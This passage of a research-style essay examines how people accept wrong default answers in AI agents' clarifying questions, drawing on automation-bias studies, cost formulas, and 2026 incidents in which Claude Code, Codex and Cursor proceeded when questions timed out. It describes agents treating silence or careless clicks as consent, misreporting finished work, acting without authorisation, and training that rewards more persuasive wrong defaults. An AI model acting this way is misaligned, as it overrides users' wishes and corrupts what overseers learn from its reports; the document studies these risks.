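A strong default effect does little harm if people still reject bad suggestions, so the harm depends largely on the wrong-acceptance rate, *a*. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for an agent's clarifying questions. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who label text, check figures, read medical images or review an assistant's advice.

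### Labels without an answer key

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. The excerpts in the main experiment came from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccines, and there were 20 possible labels, such as "Employers" for a speaker whose job had influenced their health decisions. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing as many labels as they liked. Some worked without AI suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, either in a list below the excerpt or as coloured highlights on the options. The highlights are quite similar to an agent marking an option as recommended, because people saw the model's suggestions alongside all the alternatives.

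When the five people worked alone, a majority of them chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When they could see the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. All five chose 8% of the suggested labels when they worked alone, and 38% when they saw the highlights.

Majority votes make the effect on each person look larger than it was. Suppose five people decide independently, and each has a 45% chance of choosing the model's label without seeing it suggested. At least three of them will choose it about 41% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. A rise of 25 percentage points in each person's chance could therefore produce roughly the change that Schroeder and colleagues found. This is a rough estimate because real choices weren't independent. But an agent usually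 has one user and no vote, so the effect on each person is more relevant than the effect on the majority.

The excerpts had no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether some of the extra labels were good ones that people would otherwise have overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues treated the majority's labels as correct and scored GPT-4 against them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its list, although its labels were the same both times. An agent's maker could overestimate the agent's accuracy in the same way by counting every accepted recommendation as correct.

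The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the results. People who worked alone found 4 excerpts in which a speaker had based a health decision on data. People who saw GPT-4's list found 19, so one of the rarest reasons became one of the more common ones.

People spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt when they worked alone, 66 seconds with the highlights and 78 seconds with the list. Some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions, so the suggestions could still have saved a little time on the task itself. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They did no worse on test questions with obvious answers, which suggests that they were still reading the excerpts and that the suggestions had most influence where the answer was debatable.

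### Checking a figure that is already there

To measure *a* directly, researchers need suggestions they know are wrong, so Beck and colleagues wrote their own. They borrowed the idea of dependent verification from survey research, where it means judging a supplied value instead of working it out from scratch. It is related to the reminders that some interviewers use, but the checker looks at evidence and doesn't have to rely on memory.

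Lyberg and colleagues (2012) give four reasons why checkers miss mistakes: they want to save effort, they use rules of thumb, they are less critical of a source they like or trust, and they expect the values to follow some logic. Beck and colleagues tested the first three with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. A typical screen gave a company's emissions for 2020 as 533 tonnes "according to the AI" and asked whether that was correct. Because people tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions (acquiescence), this wording may have increased the number who agreed.

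Everyone checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, to see whether a first impression would last. Four of the other seven were wrong, and only those seven counted towards the results.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones than participants who only had to click, and the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only clicked, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

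An agent's question often has the same imbalance. The user in the renaming example can accept "Remove the old name" with one keystroke, but if she wants to keep the old name for just one customer, she probably has to type that under "Other". The experiment suggests having to type will make her a little more reluctant to disagree. Her reluctance does no harm when the default is right, and may even prevent a mistaken objection, but it raises *a* when the default is wrong.

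Seeing three wrong figures first didn't clearly make people better at catching later errors, though those who hadn't noticed the early errors had no reason to become more careful. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, but it was small and most people had little chance of winning it.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Many had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Developers who choose to work with a coding agent probably like AI more than the average person does. If the same pattern holds for them, they will accept wrong suggestions more often than a sample of the general public would.

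The kind of error made the largest difference. The table pairs each kind with a similar mistake that the renaming agent could make.

| Error in the suggested figure | How often people caught it | A similar error in the renaming case |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as a wrong digit | 82% | The new name reads `custmoer_id` |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | The agent fills in another program's version number |
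| A real figure that the rules exclude | 31% | The agent recommends removal because nothing else in the code uses the old name |

*a* was about 0.18 for slips and 0.69 for errors that people could catch only if they understood the rules. The seven figures contained only four errors, so each rate rests on very few examples. But the order is plausible, and it is a problem for clarifying questions, because a capable agent will seldom misspell a name, and most of its remaining mistakes will be ones that people must understand the rules to catch.

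People who don't understand a subject can also reject a good suggestion. In the study by Beck and colleagues, 21% of people accepted a suggested figure that was correct, but that only someone who knew about two ways of counting emissions from electricity could recognize as correct. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

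### Less checking after neutral questions

The smart lock experiment described earlier is closer to an agent's clarifying questions, although its planted errors were in the recommendations that followed the questions, not in the questions themselves. Zheng and colleagues asked each participant to choose a smart lock, a car and a flat. Each decision had three firm requirements, such as installation within a week, which stayed on the screen beside the assistant's recommendation. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

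People who first answered the two neutral questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had answered none. The difference was almost as large for recommendations that contained no error, so extra time spent dealing with errors can't fully explain it. People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check, though their general trust in the assistant wasn't significantly higher.

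People who had answered questions accepted 52% of faulty recommendations, up from 39% without questions, and 76% of sound ones, up from 61%. The gap between the two rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people who had answered questions seem to have been about as good at telling sound advice from faulty advice, but they were more likely to accept both kinds. That is an advantage if the assistant is nearly always right, but two-thirds of the recommendations in this experiment were wrong.

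Acceptance also depended on where the error was. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was in the part that no question had covered. Suppose someone said she would fit the lock herself, and the assistant recommended one that she could fit but that would arrive too late. She would be less likely to notice the delay than if the assistant had never asked about installation.

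Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that they have dealt with that part of the decision. Or the recommendation may look better because it matches what they have just said, whereas people who had answered no questions received options chosen at random. Both explanations predict the results, and the experiment wasn't designed to test which was right.

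After revealing the errors, the researchers asked whether people had noticed them. People who said they had noticed an error kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem, which was almost as high as for those who had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have affected these reports, but they suggest that a vague doubt rarely stops people from accepting a suggestion. Most participants had said that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

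Even these errors were among the easier ones to find. In a pilot study, six of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed a recommendation that misreported its source.

Neither group saw a default answer, so the experiment shows that a neutral question can also be risky. Suppose the renaming agent asks, without suggesting an answer, what to do with the old name, and the user tells it to keep the name working. The agent does so for new orders but misses refunds, then reports, "I kept `cust_ref` working, as you asked." The user may check that part of the work less carefully than if she had never discussed it with the agent.

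The same design could test recommendations by marking one of the two options "(Recommended)" for half of the people who answer questions. The researchers would then compare the two groups' answers and how closely each group checked the result.

### Doctors and wrong advice

The largest body of research on automation bias concerns medicine, where the users are experts and a wrong suggestion can hurt someone. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, and health care was the most common subject. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which somebody acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which somebody fails to act because the system gave no warning. The user in the renaming example makes an error of commission if she clicks on a recommendation to remove the old name, and an error of omission if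 the agent never mentions outside software and she doesn't think of it. Removing the recommendation label from the options can prevent only errors of commission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

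These falls exaggerate the harm a little, since correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists reach 80%. But the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In another experiment in the review, 30 doctors read heart traces with automated diagnoses, half of which were incorrect. Incorrect diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among heart specialists in training, and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

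People sometimes rely on advice even when they distrust it or rate it poorly. Radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues (2021) rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. In a recent pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Users' doubts about an agent may therefore affect their answers less than they expect.

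Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgement at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. This rate counts only judgements that an expert had got right alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the mammogram results.

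Rosbach and colleagues also describe a measure that suits prefilled numbers, the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − own answer) / (advice − own answer).

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. In the earlier example of anchoring, the user would have kept the old name for 180 days, saw 30 in the field and wrote 60. Her weight of advice was

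(60 − 180) / (30 − 180) = 0.8.

That is more weight than people usually give advice. The average in studies is about 0.3, which would have brought her answer down to 135 days. Family doctors who estimated cancer risk with an AI's help gave its advice a weight of about 0.54, and the pathologists gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own. The AI's influence grew when they were short of time.

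Giving an adviser's estimate about half the weight can be sensible when the estimate is independent and well-founded, but a user who sees a prefilled 30 can't tell whether the agent made that kind of estimate.

### When accepting is the right thing to do

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of ears and then saw an AI's recommendation. Their diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches led to the right diagnosis.

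The same figures show that *a* was at most about a third. The clinicians accepted 16 wrong recommendations. In another 33 cases they rejected a recommendation and ended up with the right diagnosis, so the AI must have been wrong. That makes at least 49 wrong recommendations that differed from the clinicians' own initial view, of which they accepted 16. A third is still a high rate for trained people, but the AI was wrong so rarely that it did far more good than harm. Over all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing its advice and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

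People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with an AI. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from its help and let it mislead them on 1.7%. The paper also cites a systematic review that found that too little reliance is more common than too much.

A supporter of recommendations could reasonably conclude that users ignore good advice at least as often as they accept bad advice. But one mistake can do much more harm than the other, as in the renaming case.

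### Why the rates differ so much

The rates at which people accepted wrong suggestions in these experiments ranged from under a fifth to more than two-thirds, and some studies found no automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

People seem more likely to correct wrong suggestions when they have a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers on subjects they had no reason to care about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Knowledge also helps. In a wound care study that Romeo and Conti describe, people with specific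 training were less likely to agree with wrong advice. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less susceptible. However, the mammogram results show that expertise isn't full protection.

Romeo and Conti also describe experiments in which people followed advice selectively. In one, participants in the Netherlands decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on an algorithm's low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. People who accept only the advice that suits them don't have automation bias in the strict sense, but they can still accept a wrong default. For example, a developer who wants to finish the renaming today will probably welcome the agent's claim that nothing else uses the old name.

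### Suggestions about the user's own wishes

In most of these experiments, people judged something unrelated to their own work, such as an image or a table of emissions, but an agent's user answers questions about her own project. She has a stake in the answer and often knows more about it than anyone else, so she will probably reject wrong suggestions more often than an online worker paid to label text.

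However, the labellers could check each suggestion against information on their screens, and they still missed many errors. The emissions table was next to the suggested figure, and the requirements for the smart lock were next to the recommendation. The renaming user has nothing on her screen that mentions her customer. She has to remember the fact that makes the default wrong, and a confident recommendation gives her no reason to try. Her wrong-acceptance rate could therefore be low for a mistake she recognises at once and high for one that depends on something she hasn't thought about for months.

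A wrong acceptance is harder to define for questions of taste. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling the style of AI writing, draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's view that people often form their preferences while they are choosing, under the influence of the options they see. A user who has never thought about the format of her log files may accept whichever format the agent suggests and come to prefer it. She had no earlier preference for the default to override, so *a* has no clear value. *a* does have a clear value in the renaming case, because the customer's software will break regardless of what the user prefers.

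Asking users afterwards why they accepted a default may not reveal their real reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people often mentioned quality and personalisation when they explained which emails they wanted AI to help with, but neither concern predicted which emails they had chosen.

Research on AI writing is closer to the case of a prefilled answer about the user's own views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposal. An AI then wrote another paragraph based on what they had told it, and they edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing which ones came from the AI. The AI's help distorted the readers' impressions, even though the writers could change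 every word. Writers may correct a statement they disagree with but leave a tone or emphasis that isn't quite theirs.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an opinionated AI assistant that suggested text as they went. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Similarly, the user in the renaming example could correctly agree that removing the old name makes the code tidier, when tidiness is the only consideration the agent has raised.

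## What an accepted default tells the agent, and when it pays

If the renaming user accepts "Remove the old name", the agent can be somewhat more confident that she wants it removed. How much more confident depends on how often people accept a default when they want something else. In experiments with wrong suggestions, that rate ranged from under a fifth to more than two-thirds.

### What the agent learns from a yes

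Assume for now that everyone who wants the default accepts it. A share *q* of users want it and accept it, and a share (1 − *q*)*a* want something else but accept it anyway. The probability that a user who accepted the default really wants it is therefore

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5. Out of 100 users, 80 want the default and accept it. Of the other 20, 10 accept it too. So 80 of the 90 users who accept want the default, and an acceptance raises the agent's confidence only from 80% to 89%. If *a* is 1, all 100 users accept, so the probability stays at 80% and the agent has interrupted the user without learning anything.

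A rejection is more informative than an acceptance. In this example, nobody rejects a default they want, so a user who rejects it must want something else. Only 10 users in 100 reject it, but all the benefit of asking comes from them, because when a user accepts, the agent does what it would have done without asking.

Real users also reject some defaults that are right. If *b* is the share who accept a right one, the formula becomes *qb* / (*qb* + (1 − *q*)*a*), and an acceptance is evidence that the default is right only if *b* is larger than *a*. In the smart lock experiment, *b* was 0.76 and *a* was 0.52 for people who had answered questions. If one of them accepted a recommendation, the chance that it was sound rose from 33% to only 42%.

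### Comparing the three policies

The ask-or-act rule described earlier leaves out the possibility that the user answers wrongly. The table includes it and compares the three views, where *L* is the loss from a wrong choice, *c* is the burden of the interruption, *s* is the extra effort of answering a neutral question, and *e* is the share of neutral questions that users answer wrongly.

| Policy | Average loss |
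|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest answer without asking | (1 − *q*)*L* |
| Ask with a default answer | (1 − *q*)*aL* + *c* |
| Ask a neutral question | *eL* + *c* + *s* |

Both kinds of question interrupt the user, so *c* makes no difference between them. The default is better than the neutral question when

*s* > ((1 − *q*)*a* − *e*)*L*.

The left side is the effort that the default saves, and the right side is the cost of the extra mistakes it causes.

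Suppose *q* is still 0.8, *a* is still 0.5, and users always answer the neutral question correctly but need 30 seconds longer. The default then causes one extra mistake in every ten questions. If a mistake wastes two minutes, that averages 12 seconds per question, so the default is better. If a mistake wastes four hours, the average is 24 minutes, and the neutral question is much better. The two are equal when a mistake wastes five minutes.

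But the agent could carry on without asking. Asking with a default is better than that only if the interruption takes less than (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)*L* of the user's time, which is 12 seconds for a two-minute mistake. Few interruptions are that short. If the interruption takes a minute, the user loses an average of 24 seconds when the agent acts without asking, 72 when it asks with a default and 90 when it asks neutrally.

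With a one-minute interruption, in fact, the default is never the best of the three in this example. The agent should act on its guess if a mistake costs less than seven and a half minutes, and ask neutrally if it costs more. If *a* falls to 0.2, the default becomes the best policy for mistakes that cost between about 6 and 12 minutes. In general, when users make no mistakes on neutral questions, a default can be the best policy only if

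*s* > *ca* / (1 − *a*).

Defaults are therefore most useful for questions that take a lot of effort to answer unaided, as long as users usually catch a wrong suggestion. Toolmakers usually make a broader case for them. The table may even overstate the value of defaults, because it leaves out cases where the user corrects a guess after the agent has acted on it.

The table also uses the same loss for every mistake. If the losses are unequal, as in the earlier example, and *a* is 0.5 for either default, recommending removal loses an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 minutes, and recommending that the name stay loses an average of 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 minutes. So keeping the name, the safer answer, is the better one to recommend, just as it was the better one to assume.

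### When users would get it wrong anyway

The renaming user might forget her customer whichever way the agent asks. Suppose 8 users in 100 choose wrongly from a neutral list, and 10 in 100 choose wrongly when there is a default. The default now causes only two extra mistakes per 100 questions, so it beats the neutral question as long as a mistake wastes less than 25 minutes, up from five.

Users may also know less than the agent. In the earlier choice between three conversion methods, for example, a random pick did much worse than the agent's recommendation. When the user knows less, the right side of the inequality is negative, so suggesting a default is better than asking a neutral question, however serious a mistake would be and even if the default saves no time.

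However, if she accepts every default, the agent could have acted on them without interrupting her and been wrong no more often. A default is more useful for someone who can't choose well from scratch but can spot some bad answers. For instance, she may not know which conversion method is best, but notice that the recommended one would delay the nightly order report.

Some users say they don't know. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent with a simulated user who sometimes gave replies such as "Not sure, whatever you think is right." The agent's answers held up even when most replies were like this, but simpler agents' answers got worse. Such a reply does little harm because the agent can detect that it contains no new information. If the user had clicked a recommended option instead, the reply would have looked like a considered answer.

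### A firm that made everyone choose

Pension plans provide a real-world comparison between a default and a required choice. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied a large American financial firm that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. In November 1997 the firm switched to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan by default.

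Three months after they were hired, 69% of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The later group took 30 months to reach the same level. The employees who had to choose don't seem to have chosen carelessly, since on average they picked savings rates close to those that similar employees in the later group had after 30 months. But the firm replaced paper forms with telephone calls when it stopped requiring a choice, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the two changes.

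They also modeled when an employer should set a default. In the model, employees put off rejecting a default that doesn't suit them because a more convenient time may come. A default in the middle of the range works well when most people want roughly the same savings rate. Requiring employees to choose is better when they tend to procrastinate and want very different rates.

Procrastination matters less for an agent's question, since the agent waits and the user has to press something either way. Varied preferences still matter, because variety lowers *q*. If users are split evenly among four answers, a fixed default can be right for only a quarter of them.

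An agent can do better by fitting the default to the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that an employer could do this too, and that only the differences among people who get the same default would then matter. In the renaming case, two users with identical code may still differ in whether an outside customer needs the old name.

Whether to offer a default also depends on what people know. The model assumes that employees know what they need better than their employer does. Carroll and colleagues think this is reasonable for savings rates but not for investments, where many people know little and treat the default as advice. They suggest that a firm could require employees to choose a savings rate but give them a default investment. The renaming agent could likewise ask about outside software without suggesting an answer, but recommend a conversion method.

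The model also shows that a default near one end of the range is sometimes better than the one the fewest people would reject, because people who want something very different opt out at once instead of living with a poor fit for years. A default that is close but wrong can be a problem for an agent's user too. If she needs the old name to work for 180 days, she would probably correct a prefilled 0 immediately, but she might accept 120.

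### Finding out what users want

All these comparisons need values for *q* and *a*, but an agent's records show only how often users accept, which is *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*. This rate would be 90% if the agent were right 80% of the time and users accepted half of its mistakes. It would also be 90% if the agent were right 90% of the time and users caught every mistake, or if it were right half the time and users accepted 80% of its mistakes.

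More records of the same kind won't settle the matter. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who learn from the outcomes of repeated choices. If someone misperceives those outcomes in a fixed way, some unbiased person in different circumstances would make exactly the same choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two made them. Confirmation bias, where people discount outcomes that contradict their beliefs, is easier to identify if the observer can intervene, for example by making the person's favoured option fail several times in a row.

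An agent's maker can change the default instead of making something fail. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what can be learned from this. At the firm it studied, 49% of employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% were in it when the firm enrolled them automatically. Presumably, the 49% who signed up wanted to be in the plan and the 14% who opted out didn't. The remaining 37% went along with whichever default they had.

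Among the people whose choice didn't depend on the default, 49 / (49 + 14), or about 78%, wanted to be in the plan. For the whole workforce, the share could be anywhere from 49% to 86%, depending on what the other 37% wanted. Goldin and Reck estimate 75% if those people wanted the same thing as others of the same age, sex, race and pay, and 69% if people followed the default because they had little at stake.

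The maker of the renaming agent could recommend removing the name to a random half of users and keeping it to the rest. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second choose removal, then 60% choose it under either default, 10% choose to keep the name under either, and 30% follow the recommendation. The hit rate for removal lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and *a* lies between 0 and 0.75. If the followers want removal as often as everyone else does, *q* is about 0.86 and *a* is 0.3. This estimate may be too optimistic, since the followers could include many people who haven't thought about outside software.

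This method assumes that making an option the default never causes people to reject it, so the results can be wrong if some users reject an option because the agent recommends it. The method also counts any choice that stays the same under both defaults as a real preference, but a user may choose removal under either default because she never thinks of her customer. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that they can't correct a mistake that people make under every version of the question. Reminding a randomly chosen group of users about outside software could show how common this mistake is.

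### When the agent learns from its own suggestions

A wrong estimate of *q* does more damage if the agent uses it to decide what to ask next time. Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5, but the agent counts every acceptance as a correct guess. It will record a hit rate of 90% without becoming more accurate, much as GPT-4 scored better against people who had seen its labels. It will then value a question with a default half as much as before, so it will ask less often and users will have fewer chances to correct it. If users get used to accepting and *a* rises to 0.8, the recorded hit rate will reach 96%.

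Training could have the same effect. If a developer rewards an agent for every default that users accept, the agent can raise its acceptance rate from 90% to 96% either by improving *q* from 0.8 to 0.92 or by making its wrong defaults more convincing, so that *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both changes earn the same reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on a related risk. People compare pairs of examples with a statistic displayed beside each, without being told to use it. The experiment tests whether the display changes their preferences and what a program learns from them.

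Agents with memory already make a similar mistake. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with six memory set-ups on scripted conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in another she moves on without responding. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask her in the second. No combination of model and memory set-up got both cases right more than 23% of the time.

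They also examined what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored in memory. The agents had recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals still there as confirmed information or facts about the user. Ignoring a proposal differs from accepting a default, and most of the models were small and cheap. But an agent that records silence as agreement seems unlikely to distinguish a considered click on "(Recommended)" from a careless one.

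Reasoning alone didn't help much. When a DeepSeek model received only the assistant's proposals, reasoning raised its score from 4% to 7%. When its input also showed whether the user had accepted each proposal, the model scored 43% without reasoning and 73% with it.

Memory can also fail to preserve how strong the evidence was. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that agents often store a claim without its basis, so a preference the user has confirmed many times looks the same as an incidental remark. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which repeated summaries turn a mild preference into a strong one. In the renaming case, "accepted removal once" could become "prefers to remove old names" and later "never keep old names".

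The agent might then tell the user, "You normally remove old names, so I'll do that here." This looks like a reminder of her own decision, although the idea came from the agent. In the German welfare survey, 64% of people accepted a false reminder of this kind. An agent may also follow a stored preference despite good evidence against it. In one case in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent kept recommending a model called Atlas after acknowledging that a rival had better numbers.

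Repeated acceptances may add less evidence than they seem to. If *q* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5, three independent acceptances raise the probability that the user wants the default to 97%. If the people who overlook an unwanted default once overlook it every time, the probability stays at 89% after the first acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions tend to come from developers who accepted a larger share of earlier ones. Those developers may get better suggestions, or they may simply accept more readily.

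Reusing an answer also increases the harm from a wrong one. A mistake that wastes two minutes wastes 20 if the agent repeats it in ten tasks. With the one-minute interruption from the original example, that loss makes the neutral question the best of the three policies. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) presents a web agent that chooses its questions with later tasks in mind. When its calculations left out the burden of asking, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net benefit fell. An agent with a memory should therefore ask more carefully about preferences it will reuse, but it shouldn't ask about everything.

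An agent could prevent much of this feedback by storing how it got an answer along with the answer. Chen and colleagues added a record of who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied, and the agent checked this record before important actions. With one memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 30% to 9% for one model and from 44% to 8% for another. An agent could similarly record "accepted the recommended removal; outside software not discussed". It could then give that answer less weight than one the user typed herself, and ask her again before removing another name.

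## What should happen when nobody answers

The user who asked for the rename may have gone home by the time the agent asks about the old name. If the question has a time limit, the agent can carry on without her. In the strongest form of default, it removes the old name as though she had told it to, even though it has learned nothing from her silence about what she wants.

In 2026, questions from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) could close without an answer, and users of all three objected.

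### Claude Code's 60-second limit

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of Claude Code, in which the agent continued without an answer if the user hadn't replied to a question within 60 seconds. Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*, list more than thirty changes but not this one. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an outside record of new versions, lists new settings for countdowns when the user is "AFK" (away from the keyboard).

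Olaf Alders, a developer who examined the program's code, gave the fullest account of how the limit worked. According to a summary in nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), the question looked like any other for the first 40 seconds, and a countdown appeared only for the last 20. When the time ran out, the tool sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and to use its best judgement. If the user had answered only part of a set of questions, the program submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest.

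A complaint on GitHub drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. At first, users could turn off the time limit only through an undocumented setting, which they shared with one another. Anthropic reversed the change in version 2.1.200, released on 3 July. Questions now wait for an answer unless the user turns on a time limit.

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who built the question tool and made the change, apologised on the forum Hacker News. He had heard from many users that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside Anthropic was good, but he wrote that the limit should have been optional and listed in the release notes. One user agreed that the problem was real. They had left a project to run for hours and came back to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask a question.

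Thariq added that he hadn't really meant the tool to be "a safety gate", though some users had come to treat it as one. Claude Code has separate permission prompts, which appear before the agent runs a command or changes a file, and the time limit never applied to them. But some users turn those prompts off or approve whole groups of commands in advance, so a question may be their last chance to stop the agent. Anthropic also passes both questions and permission requests to outside developers' applications through the same function, so users of those applications may not see much difference between them.

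Permission prompts wouldn't help much in the renaming case anyway. The agent would ask to edit the file that reads incoming orders, and the user would say yes because she had asked for the edit. Only the clarifying question is about whether her customer's software will still work.

Sixty seconds is short even for someone at her desk. In the smart lock experiment, people took about a minute or longer to review a single recommendation. The timer tracks only how long the dialog has been idle, so a user who is reading the options or phoning her customer can look the same as one who has left the room. A visible countdown might also rush her into accepting the default, as time pressure did in the experiments by White and colleagues.

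### What the agent does when time runs out

Users who want a time limit can now choose 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When the time runs out, Claude Code continues with whatever options the user had already selected, according to Anthropic's settings documentation. Ishikawa (2026) adds in *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* that it doesn't fall back on the "Recommended" option and submits no selection if the user hasn't made one.

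Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, probably describes the same behavior as the previous account. The article, a machine translation, first says that Claude Code adopts the "pre-selected" option, which sounds like a default chosen by the agent, but later describes this as the option selected in the dialog when time runs out.

If the user selects nothing, the agent presumably has to decide for itself, as it did in version 2.1.198. An agent that has just recommended removing the old name will probably remove it. The result may be the same as if the program had submitted the recommended option, but because the agent has received no answer from the user, it can report the choice as an assumption instead of an instruction.

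A selection that the user never submitted isn't clear evidence either. Claude Code would treat it as her answer, even though she may have selected "Remove the old name" and then gone to look up who still uses it.

Anthropic reads this setting only from the user's personal settings and ignores it in project settings. So a developer who wants unattended jobs to keep running can't make her colleagues' silence count as an answer by adding a line to their shared code.

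### Skipped and timed questions in Codex

An early version of OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex went further than Claude Code. If the user didn't answer a question about preferences, Codex was to proceed with the recommended option and record it as an assumption. One sample question is whether to enable a database migration, which changes how a system stores its data, in the next release, and the recommended answer is "Yes". If a user skipped this question, the migration would be in her plan, though she could remove it before work started if she read the plan carefully.

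By the summer, Codex questions could also have a time limit. Mercer explains that the model can set a limit when it asks a question, and the program that displays the question may settle it when the time is up. In Claude Code, by contrast, the user sets the limit. At the end of July, Codex had no setting to turn off time limits. Users could tell the model not to add one, but some reported that it still did, so Mercer recommends a small script that deletes the limit before the question appears.

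Mercer also suggests a rule for unattended work. If the agent is only reading, it can choose the narrowest option, but it should stop and wait before it changes files, sends messages, or buys or deletes anything. This rule is simple to follow but stricter than the renaming case requires, because keeping the old name working means changing files but does almost no harm if the user would have preferred to remove the old name.

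### When a lost connection looks like a decision

Cursor's agent sometimes received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when nobody had skipped anything. To test this, Baillie (2026, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*) left eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours. The agent received the message for all eight, after delays of 18 minutes to more than three hours. In at least one case, the message arrived while Baillie was still typing, and the answer never reached the agent.

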